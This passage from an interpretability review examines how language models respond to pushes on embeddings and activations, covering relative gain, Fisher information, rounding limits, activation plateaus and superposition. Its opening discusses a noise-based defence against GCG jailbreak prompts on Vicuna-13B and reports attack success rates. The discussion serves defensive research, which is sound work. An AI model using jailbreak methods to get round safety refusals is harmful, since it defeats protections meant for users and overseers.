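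At the input embeddings, the best evidence comes from a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) added noise to the embeddings of the user's text in Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama. They ran ten noisy copies of each prompt and took a majority vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the answer. Without noise, 94% of attacks generated with a method called GCG succeeded. For each kind of noise, they report how high a noise setting, σ, it took to bring the success rate from near its original level down to zero. For isotropic noise, σ is the size per coordinate, so with Vicuna's 5,120 dimensions the noise vector's typical length is σ × √5120, or about 72σ. For the other two kinds in the table, the typical length is σ itself.

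| Noise | Range of σ | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, or only at right angles to the embedding | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| "Soft" directional: each coordinate's noise scaled by the embedding's own coordinate | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| "Hard" directional: only along the embedding | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

The model tolerates 20 to 30 times as much noise along the embedding as in random directions when the noise is measured by σ, but less than half as much when it is measured by length. So these results don't support the idea that changes along the embedding are harmless. They fit the result for TinyLlama, which shares the Llama architecture with Vicuna, better than the result for Pythia. They are weak evidence about sensitivity in general, because the outcome is whether a fragile attack string keeps working. Large noise along an embedding can also reverse its direction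 as well as change its length.

Longer embedding vectors might make a model more or less stable. Wang and colleagues asked models the same reasoning questions with many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied. Answers varied more for questions with longer input embeddings (correlation 0.506) and, more weakly, for those with longer last hidden states (0.229). Their theorem implies the same relation, because the perturbation a model can tolerate shrinks as the vectors get longer, but they state the opposite in one sentence of their introduction.

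Neither the theorem nor the correlation shows that longer embeddings cause instability in ordinary models. The theorem concerns a simplified attention model without normalisation layers, and normalisation alone has the opposite effect, since the gain c/||x|| falls as x gets longer. The correlation pools four models, and Llama-2-7B's answers varied roughly two to five times as much as Qwen3-8B's, so a difference in embedding length between models could produce much of the correlation. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing, for each question, the prompt with the smallest product of the two lengths. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 32.3%, compared with 27.6% for the best rival method. On the mathematics questions, however, the advantage was at most 0.2 points for either model tested.

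Angular matching does not specify which perpendicular direction to turn towards, and the angles it uses depend on the choice of zero point. Because real activations share a mean, they can all lie within a fairly narrow cone. If two unrelated activations are typically 20° apart in one model and 80° apart in another, a 10° turn covers half the angle to an unrelated text in the first model and an eighth in the second.

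### Relative gain and its ceiling

Any factor that multiplies all gains equally drops out of the relative gain:

relative gain = ||Jv|| / √(sum of the squared singular values / d).

Suppose J stretches the first of four axes by 10 and leaves the others alone, and take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which has length 1. Then:

- Jv = (6, 0.8, 0, 0), so the gain is √36.64 = 6.05
- random directions have a root-mean-square gain of √(103/4) = 5.07
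- the relative gain is 6.05/5.07 = 1.19

If the model stores all its inputs on a scale ten times as large, the first two figures fall to 0.605 and 0.507, but the relative gain is still 1.19. Rescaling all the outputs doesn't change the relative gain either. The researcher can estimate the denominator from the average squared gain over a sample of random pushes, without computing all of J. Even in the worst case, where J has a single non-zero singular value, 100 random pushes give the root-mean-square gain with a standard error of about 7%.

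Relative gain does not remove the effect of width. The squared singular values sum to at least the square of the largest one, σ₁, so the root-mean-square gain is at least σ₁/√d. No direction has a gain above σ₁, and therefore

relative gain ≤ σ₁ / (σ₁/√d) = √d.

The maximum relative gain is 27.7 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A relative gain of 10 is therefore 36% of the maximum in GPT-2 small and 16% in the larger model.

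On the Llama-3.1-8B prompt that Islam and colleagues used, the top direction's relative gain was at most about 54, compared with this ceiling of 64. The limit of 54 can be calculated from just the two largest singular values, 615.3 and 386.9. Their squares sum to about 528,000, so the root-mean-square gain is at least √(528,000/4,096), or 11.4, and 615.3 divided by 11.4 is about 54. Including the third to fiftieth values adds at least 46,000 to the sum of squares and lowers the limit to about 52.

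The ceiling is the same factor of √d that Fawzi and colleagues found in image classifiers. Their 2016 paper is the usual starting point for comparing worst-case and random noise, although *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already defined robustness to both. With two labels, the classifier's decision depends only on the difference between their scores. The Jacobian J therefore has one row and one non-zero singular value, so the most sensitive direction reaches the ceiling exactly. A language model has many outputs, and its ratio is lower to the extent that several input directions affect them.

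Because of the ceiling, a report of relative gain should also include the direction's percentile among random draws. In the four-dimensional example, v has a higher gain than 72% of random directions. But in a model with 4,096 dimensions, where half the singular values are 2 and the rest are 1, random gains cluster so tightly that a relative gain of 1.19 would exceed that of any random draw a researcher could expect to see. In wide models the percentile will often be close to 100, so it can't replace the relative gain. It is also useful to include the largest singular value, so that readers can see how far the direction falls short of the most sensitive one.

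### Measuring the output in probabilities

All these measures still require a choice of output. The Fisher matrix G uses the model's probabilities as that output. For a small push v, the KL divergence between the probabilities before and after the push is about ½v'Gv, where v' is v written as a row.

At the last layer, Mabrok gives G explicitly. If W is the matrix that produces the logits and p is the list of token probabilities, then

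G = W'(diag(p) − pp')W,

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The proof takes one step. Pushing the hidden state changes the logarithm of a token's probability at a rate given by that token's row of W minus the average row, with each row weighted by its token's probability. Averaging the products of these differences gives the covariance of the rows, which is the formula above. A direction therefore has a large effect if it separates tokens that the model considers likely. For an earlier layer, with J running from that layer to the last hidden state and H standing for the last-layer matrix, G = J'HJ.

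In the two-token model, v'Gv is zero for (1, 1)/√2, as it should be. The formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.197 for a push of length 0.5 in either direction along (1, −1)/√2. The actual values were 0.153 one way and 0.228 the other, so the approximation is already rough at this length.

The Fisher prediction can be very accurate for shorter pushes in real models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, computed G before each push and compared the predicted KL divergence with the measured one in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt type, covering 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The measured value was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the prediction, with a median of 1.000. Picozzi also switched off individual SAE latents in Pythia-410M in 303 tests. The Fisher prediction ranked the resulting changes in output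 almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.997), somewhat better than the strength of the latent's activation did (0.896).

The Fisher matrix makes G depend on the model's confidence. With two tokens, G is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%. The same movement in the logits therefore affects KL divergence about 25 times as much in the first case. A model that is usually confident will look stable for this reason, so comparisons across models should either use prompts on which the models are similarly confident or divide each direction's effect by the average over random directions, (sum of the diagonal entries of G)/d.

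Dividing by this average makes the measure depend on width again. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues of the last-layer Fisher matrix, which are the values of v'Gv along the matrix's principal axes, fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank from the second to the eightieth. If that pattern held for all ranks, the top direction would have 136 times the average effect in a model with 1,024 dimensions and 460 times in one with 4,096, even though both models follow the same pattern.

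Models also divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities aren't about the same events. Picozzi therefore converts each model's prediction into probabilities for the first byte of the text that follows. Bytes are the same for every model, but the conversion loses some information because tokens that start with the same byte count as one outcome.

### Activations in other coordinates

Picozzi also gives a more basic argument against measuring pushes by their length. If we replace every activation h at some layer with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and multiply by the inverse of A before the next computation, the model gives the same probabilities for every text. But unless A is a rotation or a uniform rescaling, this changes the lengths of activations by different factors and changes the angles between them. Behaviour alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates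 to the new ones.

This affects relative gain. In the example where J stretches the first axis by 10, suppose the model stores the first coordinate at ten times its value and later divides it by 10. J then stretches all four axes equally, so every direction has a relative gain of 1. The model behaves as before, but it no longer has a most sensitive direction. The meaning of "isotropic" also changes, because directions drawn evenly in one set of coordinates are not evenly spread in the other.

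Ordinary length is a reasonable choice for studying how a particular network works, because RMSNorm divides by it and a model with one stretched axis would need a different normalisation formula. That argument doesn't help much when comparing the behaviour of two networks, since two models could agree on every prediction and still have different relative gains.

For each of ten models, Picozzi computed the distance between the model's predictions for every pair of contexts, then checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 when he used distances between middle-layer activations. Outputs are therefore a better basis than these activations for comparing models, although this result doesn't show which perturbation in one model corresponds to which in another.

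The Fisher matrix solves half of the problem. In the new coordinates the push v becomes Av, and G becomes the matrix for which the predicted KL divergence is the same as before. So everyone agrees on the effect of a given push, but not on its size. A measure of size that survives the change is also necessary, and the covariance matrix S of the model's activations can supply one. The following derivation is not from Picozzi or any other published source. Define

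Q(v) = d × v'Gv / [(v'S⁻¹v) × tr(GS)],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Under the change of coordinates, v becomes Av, S becomes ASA', and G becomes (A⁻¹)'GA⁻¹. Then:

- v'Gv becomes v'A'(A⁻¹)'GA⁻¹Av = v'Gv
- v'S⁻¹v becomes v'A'(A⁻¹)'S⁻¹A⁻¹Av = v'S⁻¹v
- tr(GS) becomes tr((A⁻¹)'GA⁻¹ASA') = tr((A⁻¹)'GSA') = tr(GS), since moving A' to the front of a product doesn't change its trace

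All three parts stay the same, so Q does too. The quantity v'S⁻¹v is the squared size of the push in standard deviations of the model's real activations, so a push counts as large if it is unusual. The term tr(GS) is the average of u'Gu over random pushes u with covariance S. Q is therefore the effect of v per squared standard deviation, relative to the average effect of covariance-matched random pushes. Its square root can be compared with relative gain.

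In the four-dimensional example, let G = J'J and suppose real activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the others. Then v'Gv = 36.64, v'S⁻¹v = 0.36/4 + 0.64 = 0.73 and tr(GS) = 403, so Q is 0.50 and its square root is 0.71.

| Measure for v | Original coordinates | All coordinates ten times as large | Only the first ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 6.05 | 0.605 | 1 |
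| Relative gain | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1 |
| √Q | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the GPT-2 work, Lee and Heimersheim chose covariance-matched control directions in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates, since a random draw with covariance S still matches the covariance after the coordinates change. But they then compared pushes of equal Euclidean length, and which pushes count as equal depends on the coordinates.

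Q is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the researcher collects more than 4,096 activations. Even with many more, the inverse depends most on the directions in which activations vary least, which are the hardest to estimate. A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of S, but this makes Q depend on the coordinates again. Picozzi used a similar term when calculating pushes that change a chosen behaviour with little effect on the rest. When he transformed the term along with the activations, he recovered the original push almost exactly, but when he left the term unchanged, the push changed substantially.

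S also depends on the texts used to estimate it. Suppose activations along the direction for English versus French have a standard deviation of 1 in a bilingual collection and 0.1 in an English one, and are uncorrelated with activations along other directions. A push of length 1 along this direction is one standard deviation in the bilingual collection and ten in the English one, so v'S⁻¹v differs by a factor of 100. Q therefore depends on the collection of text as well as the model, and a comparison between models should use the same collection for both. Q is also subject to the ceiling, since √Q can't exceed √d. And S is only a summary of the activations. Finlayson and colleagues could tell real activations from artificial ones with the same mean and covariance, so a push of one standard deviation may still lead to a point that no text produces.

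### Noise and natural variation

For noise, equal length is the right basis. When someone adds isotropic noise to the embeddings, as Hase and colleagues did, they add it in the coordinates the model actually uses, and this gives those coordinates a standing that behaviour alone doesn't. The experimenter should scale the noise to the typical length of the vectors in each model and report relative gain, with its percentile and the largest singular value. (Rounding errors are a special case, because their size depends on the number being rounded.)

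Comparisons of natural variation should instead use equally plausible pushes. A test of whether an ordinary change of tense moves the output more than other ordinary changes in the text should use pushes that are the same number of standard deviations long, and Q or a similar measure is the better choice. The two bases for comparison can give opposite answers about the same direction. In the example, v is 1.19 times as sensitive as a typical direction when the disturbance is isotropic noise, but only 0.71 times as sensitive when the disturbance follows the variation in real text.

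## How the size of the push changes the answer

Gain describes the effect of an infinitely small push, but experiments use finite pushes, and a ranking of directions at one size may not hold at another. Rounding errors can swamp the effect of the smallest pushes. The Jacobian closely predicts the effect of somewhat larger ones. Still larger pushes may cross the edge of an activation plateau, and very large pushes wreck the output in almost any direction.

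### Pushes close to the limit of the computer's precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and language models run in several formats:

| Format | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|
| BFloat16 | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 0.00098 |
| Float32 | 0.00000012 |
| Float64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the number, so small numbers sit closer together.

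Islam and colleagues studied what this does to measured gain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They pushed the input embeddings and recorded how far the final hidden state moved, mostly in Float32. Their prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. For a push of length ε along v they computed

D(ε, v) = ||f(x + εv) − f(x)|| / ε,

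which in exact arithmetic approaches the gain ||Jv|| as ε shrinks.

At ε = 0.1, directions with larger singular values generally produced larger changes from layer to layer, as expected from J. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, this ranking disappeared. D followed a similar path for singular directions from both ends of the list, single coordinates and a random direction, and became enormous in the later layers. Islam and colleagues describe three regimes. In the first, the push is shorter than a threshold that depends on the input, and the output stays identical to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, rounding errors drive the change in the output. In the signal-dominated regime, the push has a larger effect than rounding errors. Comparing meaningful and random directions is informative only in this last regime.

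The collapse follows from the formula for D. The computer returns f(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the accumulated rounding error, so the measured value is about

||Jv + (e(x + εv) − e(x))/ε||.

Suppose the two errors differ by 10⁻⁵. At ε = 0.1 this difference changes D by at most 0.0001. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰ it contributes 100,000, so a direction with a gain of 600 and one with a gain of zero both seem to have a gain of about 100,000.

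Rounding also changes the direction of the push before the model starts computing. A push of length 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates changes each by 1.6 × 10⁻¹². Float32 numbers near 0.01 are 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so a coordinate of that size rounds back to its old value. Only coordinates very close to zero keep the change, so the remaining push no longer points along v.

Islam and colleagues also searched for the longest push that leaves the final hidden state unchanged, along each of the 4,096 singular directions for the prompt "The capital of France is". The average was 9.0 × 10⁻¹¹, with a standard deviation of only 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ even though the singular values differ enormously. A push of 10⁻¹⁰ was therefore barely long enough to change the hidden state. Within the plane of the top two directions, the limit varied by a factor of about four, from 1.8 to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, though they describe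 this as four orders of magnitude. The transitions between regimes occurred at longer pushes in BFloat16 and at much shorter ones in Float64.

### Why the median is zero and the mean is in the millions

In another test, Islam and colleagues moved the embeddings along a sensitive direction in tiny steps and divided the change in the final hidden state at each step by the step's length. They used 100 prompts from each dataset for Llama and 10 from each for GPT-OSS.

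| Model and prompts | Median | Mean | Largest distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 |

The output stays constant for long stretches and occasionally jumps. Suppose a sweep has 1,000 steps of length 10⁻¹², and the output jumps by 10⁻⁵ on ten of them. The other 990 steps have a slope of zero, so the median slope is zero. The ten jumps each have a slope of 10 million, which brings the mean slope to 100,000. Jumps in opposite directions don't cancel, so the mean can be huge even if the output ends up where it began.

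The distances in the last column are very small. If Llama's last-layer activations have a length of about 145, like those Wang and colleagues measured, the largest drift on AdvBench is less than a millionth of that length.

Such small changes can affect the output when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed a near-tie and varied the embedding by up to 10⁻⁸ in three planes, each spanned by two singular directions. Neighbouring grid points had different winning tokens 15% to 16% of the time. This rate was about the same whether the plane contained the second most sensitive direction or the least sensitive one. This is good evidence that rounding can decide a near-tie, but most predictions aren't that close.

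They conclude that sensitivity depends on the size of the push and not on the singular values, which is correct for the program as it runs at these sizes. But J still describes the function that the program approximates, as their own remedy shows. A single estimate of the gain was above 900, although the true gain cannot exceed the largest singular value, 615.3. When they added random noise of about 10⁻⁹ along the same direction and averaged the outputs over ten runs, the estimate fell to about 600, and it stayed close to that with up to 4,000 runs.

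### The range in which the response is proportional

Above the rounding level, there should be a range in which doubling the push doubles the response. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. They perturbed the embeddings and measured the displacement in the middle layers. The displacement grew as the length of the initial perturbation to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give 1. For the smallest perturbations, it levelled off at about 0.0005, which matches the gap between adjacent FP16 numbers from 0.5 to 1.

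A push that is longer than the rounding noise in one format can therefore be shorter than the noise in another. Jaca and colleagues mostly used pushes of length 0.00035 or 0.0004, which they chose to be just above the noise but too short to change the first token the model writes. These lengths are close enough to the noise that rounding may contribute to some of the later results.

### Plateaus and their edges

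At longer pushes, the response may quite suddenly stop being proportional to the length of the push. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B of two prompts at the last token after the first layer, and replaced A with a point on the straight line between them. They measured how far this moved the last layer's output from the output for A, as a fraction of the distance between the outputs for A and B. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

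Janiak and colleagues gradually moved Qwen2-0.5B's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They infer that activations lie in stable regions, with similar prompts sharing a region and dissimilar prompts occupying separate ones. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book extracts, the jumps were steeper in larger models. The jumps were almost absent before training and became steeper during it.

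The jumps are well documented, but their connection with meaning is less so. The fraction always runs from 0 to 1, however small the total change is, so a straight line doesn't by itself show that two prompts share a region. The result of the larger similarity test may also reflect the prompts' last tokens rather than their meaning. Pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token but otherwise had little in common, such as "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", while pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After a single layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends heavily on which token is there. Janiak and colleagues also found a weaker contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts in the larger Qwen2 models. They saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva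 and Heimersheim later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, looked for the source of these jumps in GPT-2 Large. They again moved between the activations of two prompts that differed only in the last token, but followed the change through every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus and steepened the boundary between them. Pushing at an earlier layer had the same effect as measuring at a later one, so the number of layers in between mattered most, though earlier layers contributed somewhat more than later ones.

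Gentle curves in successive layers can add up to a sharp jump. Let t be the position between A and B, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. A point at 0.30 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three, while a point at 0.70 moves to 0.96 after three. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer, 3.4 after three and 58 after ten. This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the suggestion in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) that successive MLPs push an activation towards a nearby real one.

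Shinkle and Heimersheim trace the plateaus to the MLPs. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed along the whole path, whereas fixing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm produced almost the same curves. They also measured the overall size of each MLP's Jacobian, which was low on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. The gain at a real activation can therefore be a poor guide to what happens once a push reaches the boundary. But the overall size of a Jacobian gives only the average gain over random directions, so the spike doesn't show that meaningful directions become especially sensitive there.

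Differences in depth make models harder to compare. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, so some of the extra sharpness that Janiak and colleagues found in the larger model may come from its depth.

Jaca and colleagues found that a tiny push grows rapidly in the first few layers. This is compatible with plateaus because they measured the push's absolute length, whereas the plateau studies measure change relative to the distance between two prompts. If a push grows tenfold while the distance between the prompts grows fiftyfold, its relative size falls to a fifth of what it was.

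### Slope at zero or the push needed to cross a threshold

Two common summaries of a response curve are its slope at zero, called the gain, and the length of push at which the response passes a chosen threshold. They can rank directions in opposite orders. For example, suppose a push of length s produces a response of s along direction A and 0.2s + 0.05s³ along direction B, with both levelling off at 12. A has the larger gain, but B passes any threshold between 4 and 12 at a shorter push.

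| Length of the push | Response along A | Response along B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 |

A has five times the gain of B, but B reaches a response of 10 after a push of 5.6, while A needs a push of 10. If B is a contrastive direction and A a random one, an experimenter who measures gain will report that random directions are more sensitive, and one who uses a response threshold of 10 will report the opposite. With a threshold of 2, A is again more sensitive, since it reaches the threshold after a push of 2 and B needs a push of 3.0.

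Nonaka formally defines a plateau using a radius r around the original output. Among all the activations whose outputs fall within that radius, the plateau is the connected part that contains the original activation. Its size therefore depends on r, and a larger r can enlarge the plateau but never shrink it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure the "plateau-breaking angle", the smallest rotation of an activation that takes the response past a threshold. They first tried a single threshold for all directions, based on the response to random ones, but sensitivity measured by KL divergence varied by a factor of up to about 70. The least responsive directions never reached the threshold, and the most responsive crossed it at very small angles. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the peak response of the less responsive one. Their main result, about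 the shape of the plateau's boundary, held when they halved or doubled these thresholds and when they changed the layers or the output measure. Because the thresholds differ between pairs, a pair with a smaller angle doesn't necessarily have more sensitive directions.

Whether the response appears to jump can also depend on whether it is combined across prompts by mean or by median. If each prompt's response jumps sharply, but at angles spread evenly between 20° and 60°, the mean response rises steadily over that range, while the median response jumps at 40°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the median over 30 prompts.

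Thresholds also appear in what models write. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the activations of one of two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about dogs. Every model answered perfectly until the disturbance passed a certain strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) added SAE latents while a model was writing, and weak pushes had hardly any effect. The strength needed to lower the average answer score to 30 out of 100 varied so much between latents that the experimenters had to calibrate each one separately.

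Gain seems the better summary for disturbances that are always tiny, provided rounding doesn't dominate them. The threshold is more relevant for steering, or for any push large enough to leave the plateau. When the response is measured by KL divergence, the slope at zero is always zero, so the Fisher value v'Gv has to replace the slope.

### Very long pushes

In the last row of the invented table, the two directions are indistinguishable. Real measurements approach a similar limit. For example, in Vardhan and Teja's experiment, the gap between turning and rescaling an activation shrank with distance.

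Normalisation explains part of this. If a push is at right angles to an activation x and ten times as long, the cosine similarity between their sum and the push is 10/√101, or about 0.995. The next layer normalises this sum, so it receives almost the same vector at that position whatever the prompt was. Attention can still bring in information from other positions, but its contribution is small next to such a long push. Any remaining difference between directions then mostly reflects which tokens each one makes more likely. Strong steering in the *Endogenous Resistance* experiments produced nonsensical or repetitive text, and comparing directions at that strength would reveal little about how the model handles ordinary inputs.

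### Generating many tokens

A language model adds each token it generates to its input, so a push can have a delayed effect. Jaca and colleagues compared runs whose prompt embeddings differed by a tiny random perturbation. The model always chose the most probable token, so the choice involved no chance. In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced identical text, while their hidden states stayed close or moved closer. Once one token differed, the runs had different inputs, and their hidden states separated rapidly.

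Jaca and colleagues regard this as a sign of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. But the distance between the two runs grew in jumps, and exponential curves generally fitted it poorly. They therefore prefer to report the number of tokens until the runs first differ, which seems sensible.

A further experiment limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the push could not spread and the runs never diverged. With windows of a few tokens, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they stayed identical because the disturbed prompt dropped out of view before it had changed any token. Large windows kept the prompt in view, and the runs diverged after a delay. The length of the context can therefore determine whether a push has any visible effect.

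Even a small effect per token adds up over a long answer. Suppose a push has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, independently of the others. After 1,000 tokens, 37% of runs still match the original. With a 0.2% chance, only 14% do. After 5,000 tokens, fewer than 1% of runs match in either case, so the share of matching runs barely distinguishes the two pushes. The position of the first changed token would still distinguish them, with medians of about 693 and 346 tokens.

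Jaca and colleagues used only random pushes, so their experiment doesn't show whether meaningful ones make runs diverge sooner. A changed token also doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, since the model may still reach the same conclusion in other words.

### What an experiment should report

A comparison of directions should include the following:

- The response over a wide range of push sizes, from just above the rounding level to saturation. For a push to the residual stream, 0.1% to 100% of the activation's length would be a reasonable start.
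- The number format, with a check that halving a short push halves the response. If the response stays the same, rounding error is probably responsible. Automatic differentiation can calculate Jv directly and avoids dividing a rounding error by a tiny ε.
- The threshold, along with results at half and double its value and the share of directions that never reach it. Leaving out those directions would make the rest look typical.
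- The layer pushed and the layer measured. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim usually pushed at layer 2 and measured at layer 40, whereas GPT-2 small has only 12 layers in total, so a difference in plateau width between the two models could simply reflect their depth.

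## Whether meaningful directions outdo matched controls inside the network

There is a theoretical reason to expect a network to react more strongly to its own features than to other directions. It begins with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked what a network needs in order to compute with features stored like this. (Theirs is a workshop paper about idealised networks, not an experiment on language models.)

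### Interference between features

In their model a feature is either on or off, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. Suppose every direction has length 1. To read one feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The feature contributes 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Every other feature that is on adds the cosine between its direction and the one being read, and the sum of these cosines is the interference. In d dimensions, more than d directions can't all be perpendicular, so if there are more than d features, some pairs of directions have a nonzero cosine.

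*The Ball and the Box*, a theoretical preprint by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), points out that if k features with random directions are on in d dimensions, the interference is about √(k/d). With 100 features on in 4,096 dimensions, this is 10/64, or 0.16, so a feature that is on reads about 1 ± 0.16 and one that is off reads about 0 ± 0.16. A cut-off at 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from either value, but if the network stores 100,000 features, about 70 of those that are off will still read above it, compared with the 100 that are on.

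Li and colleagues also calculated how many dimensions a single layer needs to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are on. The number grows roughly in proportion to how many features are on at once, but only with the logarithm of how many the network stores. Storing more features therefore takes few extra dimensions, as long as few features are on at once.

Depth makes the problem worse. If each layer added independent interference of 0.16 and passed on all it received, the total after ten layers would be about 0.5, as large as the distance to the cut-off. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that accumulating errors had confined an earlier construction to a single layer. Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers, which let a deep network keep computing in superposition.

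The simplest kind of correction to picture is a threshold, which resets every reading below 0.5 to 0 and every reading above it to 1. A network with such a threshold would react very differently to different pushes:

- A push of length 0.5 along one feature's direction raises that feature's reading by 0.5, which is just enough to switch it on.
- An isotropic random push of the same length typically changes each reading by 0.008. Even the largest change among 100,000 features would be only about 0.03, so the threshold removes all of it.
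- A push that is split equally between two features gives each of them 71% of its length, so it has to be 1.41 times as long as a push along one feature before it switches anything on.

Later experiments set out to test this prediction. It is less certain than a theorem about language models would be, because the mathematics covers on/off features in very large networks without attention. The construction also shows that error correction is enough for deep computation in superposition. It does not show that trained models compute in superposition, and the evidence that they do is mostly indirect.

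### Response curves along single concepts

A forum post reported preliminary results from an early test with contrastive directions. The experimenters turned the activations of English prompts towards Mandarin in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. In Gemma they also turned male prompts towards female ones and Python code towards Haskell. They changed the activations at layer 2 (layer 7 in Qwen) and measured how far those at the second-to-last layer moved. Their random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, so these controls followed the covariance of real activations.

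The contrastive directions left the activation plateau at much smaller angles than the controls did. This held when the experimenters added the push instead of rotating the activation, when they used the KL divergence as the output, and when they pushed at layer 8.

This is the most direct evidence that a meaningful direction can outdo a matched control, because the control is demanding and the outcome is the raw response. However, it covers only three concepts, and the design favours the contrastive directions because the base prompts came from one side of each contrast. Pushing an English prompt towards Mandarin therefore moves its activations towards those of Mandarin text, whereas pushing it along the difference between two unrelated web texts moves them towards no particular region. A competent model should also react strongly to a change of language. In Qwen, a turn of about 20° made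 roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and the response curve peaked near the same angle.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed part of this advantage in their preprint of June 2026. They used 30 five-token extracts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, without choosing them to match any concept. In Gemma-2-9B, they compared the response curves for a wealth direction and a gender direction with the median curve for ten isotropic random directions. At every angle, the concept directions had more effect in at least 63% of the texts, and the median gap was significantly above zero. At some angles, though, up to 37% of the texts may have reacted at least as strongly to the random directions.

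The preprint uses random-difference directions and principal components as controls only for the exponent described below, not for raw response. The forum post has a good control but a favourable starting point. The preprint's starting point is neutral, but because its control is weak, the advantage of the wealth and gender directions in its curves could come entirely from lying where real activations vary a lot.

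### One concept against a mixture of two

The preprint's main experiment tests a narrower prediction of the interference argument, that a push along one feature should have more effect than a push of the same size split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed 33 contrastive directions at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B: 14 for concepts such as tense, sentiment and honesty, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. Each language direction was computed by contrast with English text. Of the 528 possible pairs, they kept the 318 with an absolute cosine below 0.1, because they then made the two directions in each pair perpendicular, which would badly distort the second direction if the two overlapped.

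For each pair they turned the activation, at constant length, towards one direction, then towards the other, and then towards a range of mixtures. Each time they recorded the plateau-breaking angle. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles for the two pure directions, and α the angle for a mixture with a share cos φ of the first and sin φ of the second. They then looked for the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

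This curve is a superellipse when plotted with the two bracketed terms as axes. It is a circle at p = 2 and gets closer to a square as p increases.

Suppose both pure directions break the plateau at 30°, where the sine is 0.5, and take an equal mixture, so that cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2. The formula reduces to

sin α = 0.5 × 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

- At p = 2 the last factor is 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at 30°, exactly like the pure directions.
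- At p = 2.4 the factor is 1.06, so sin α is 0.53 and the mixture needs 32°.
- As p grows without limit the factor approaches 1.41 and the mixture needs 45°, which is the case of a hard threshold for each feature.

An exponent of 2.4 therefore means that an equal mixture must go about 6% further than either pure direction.

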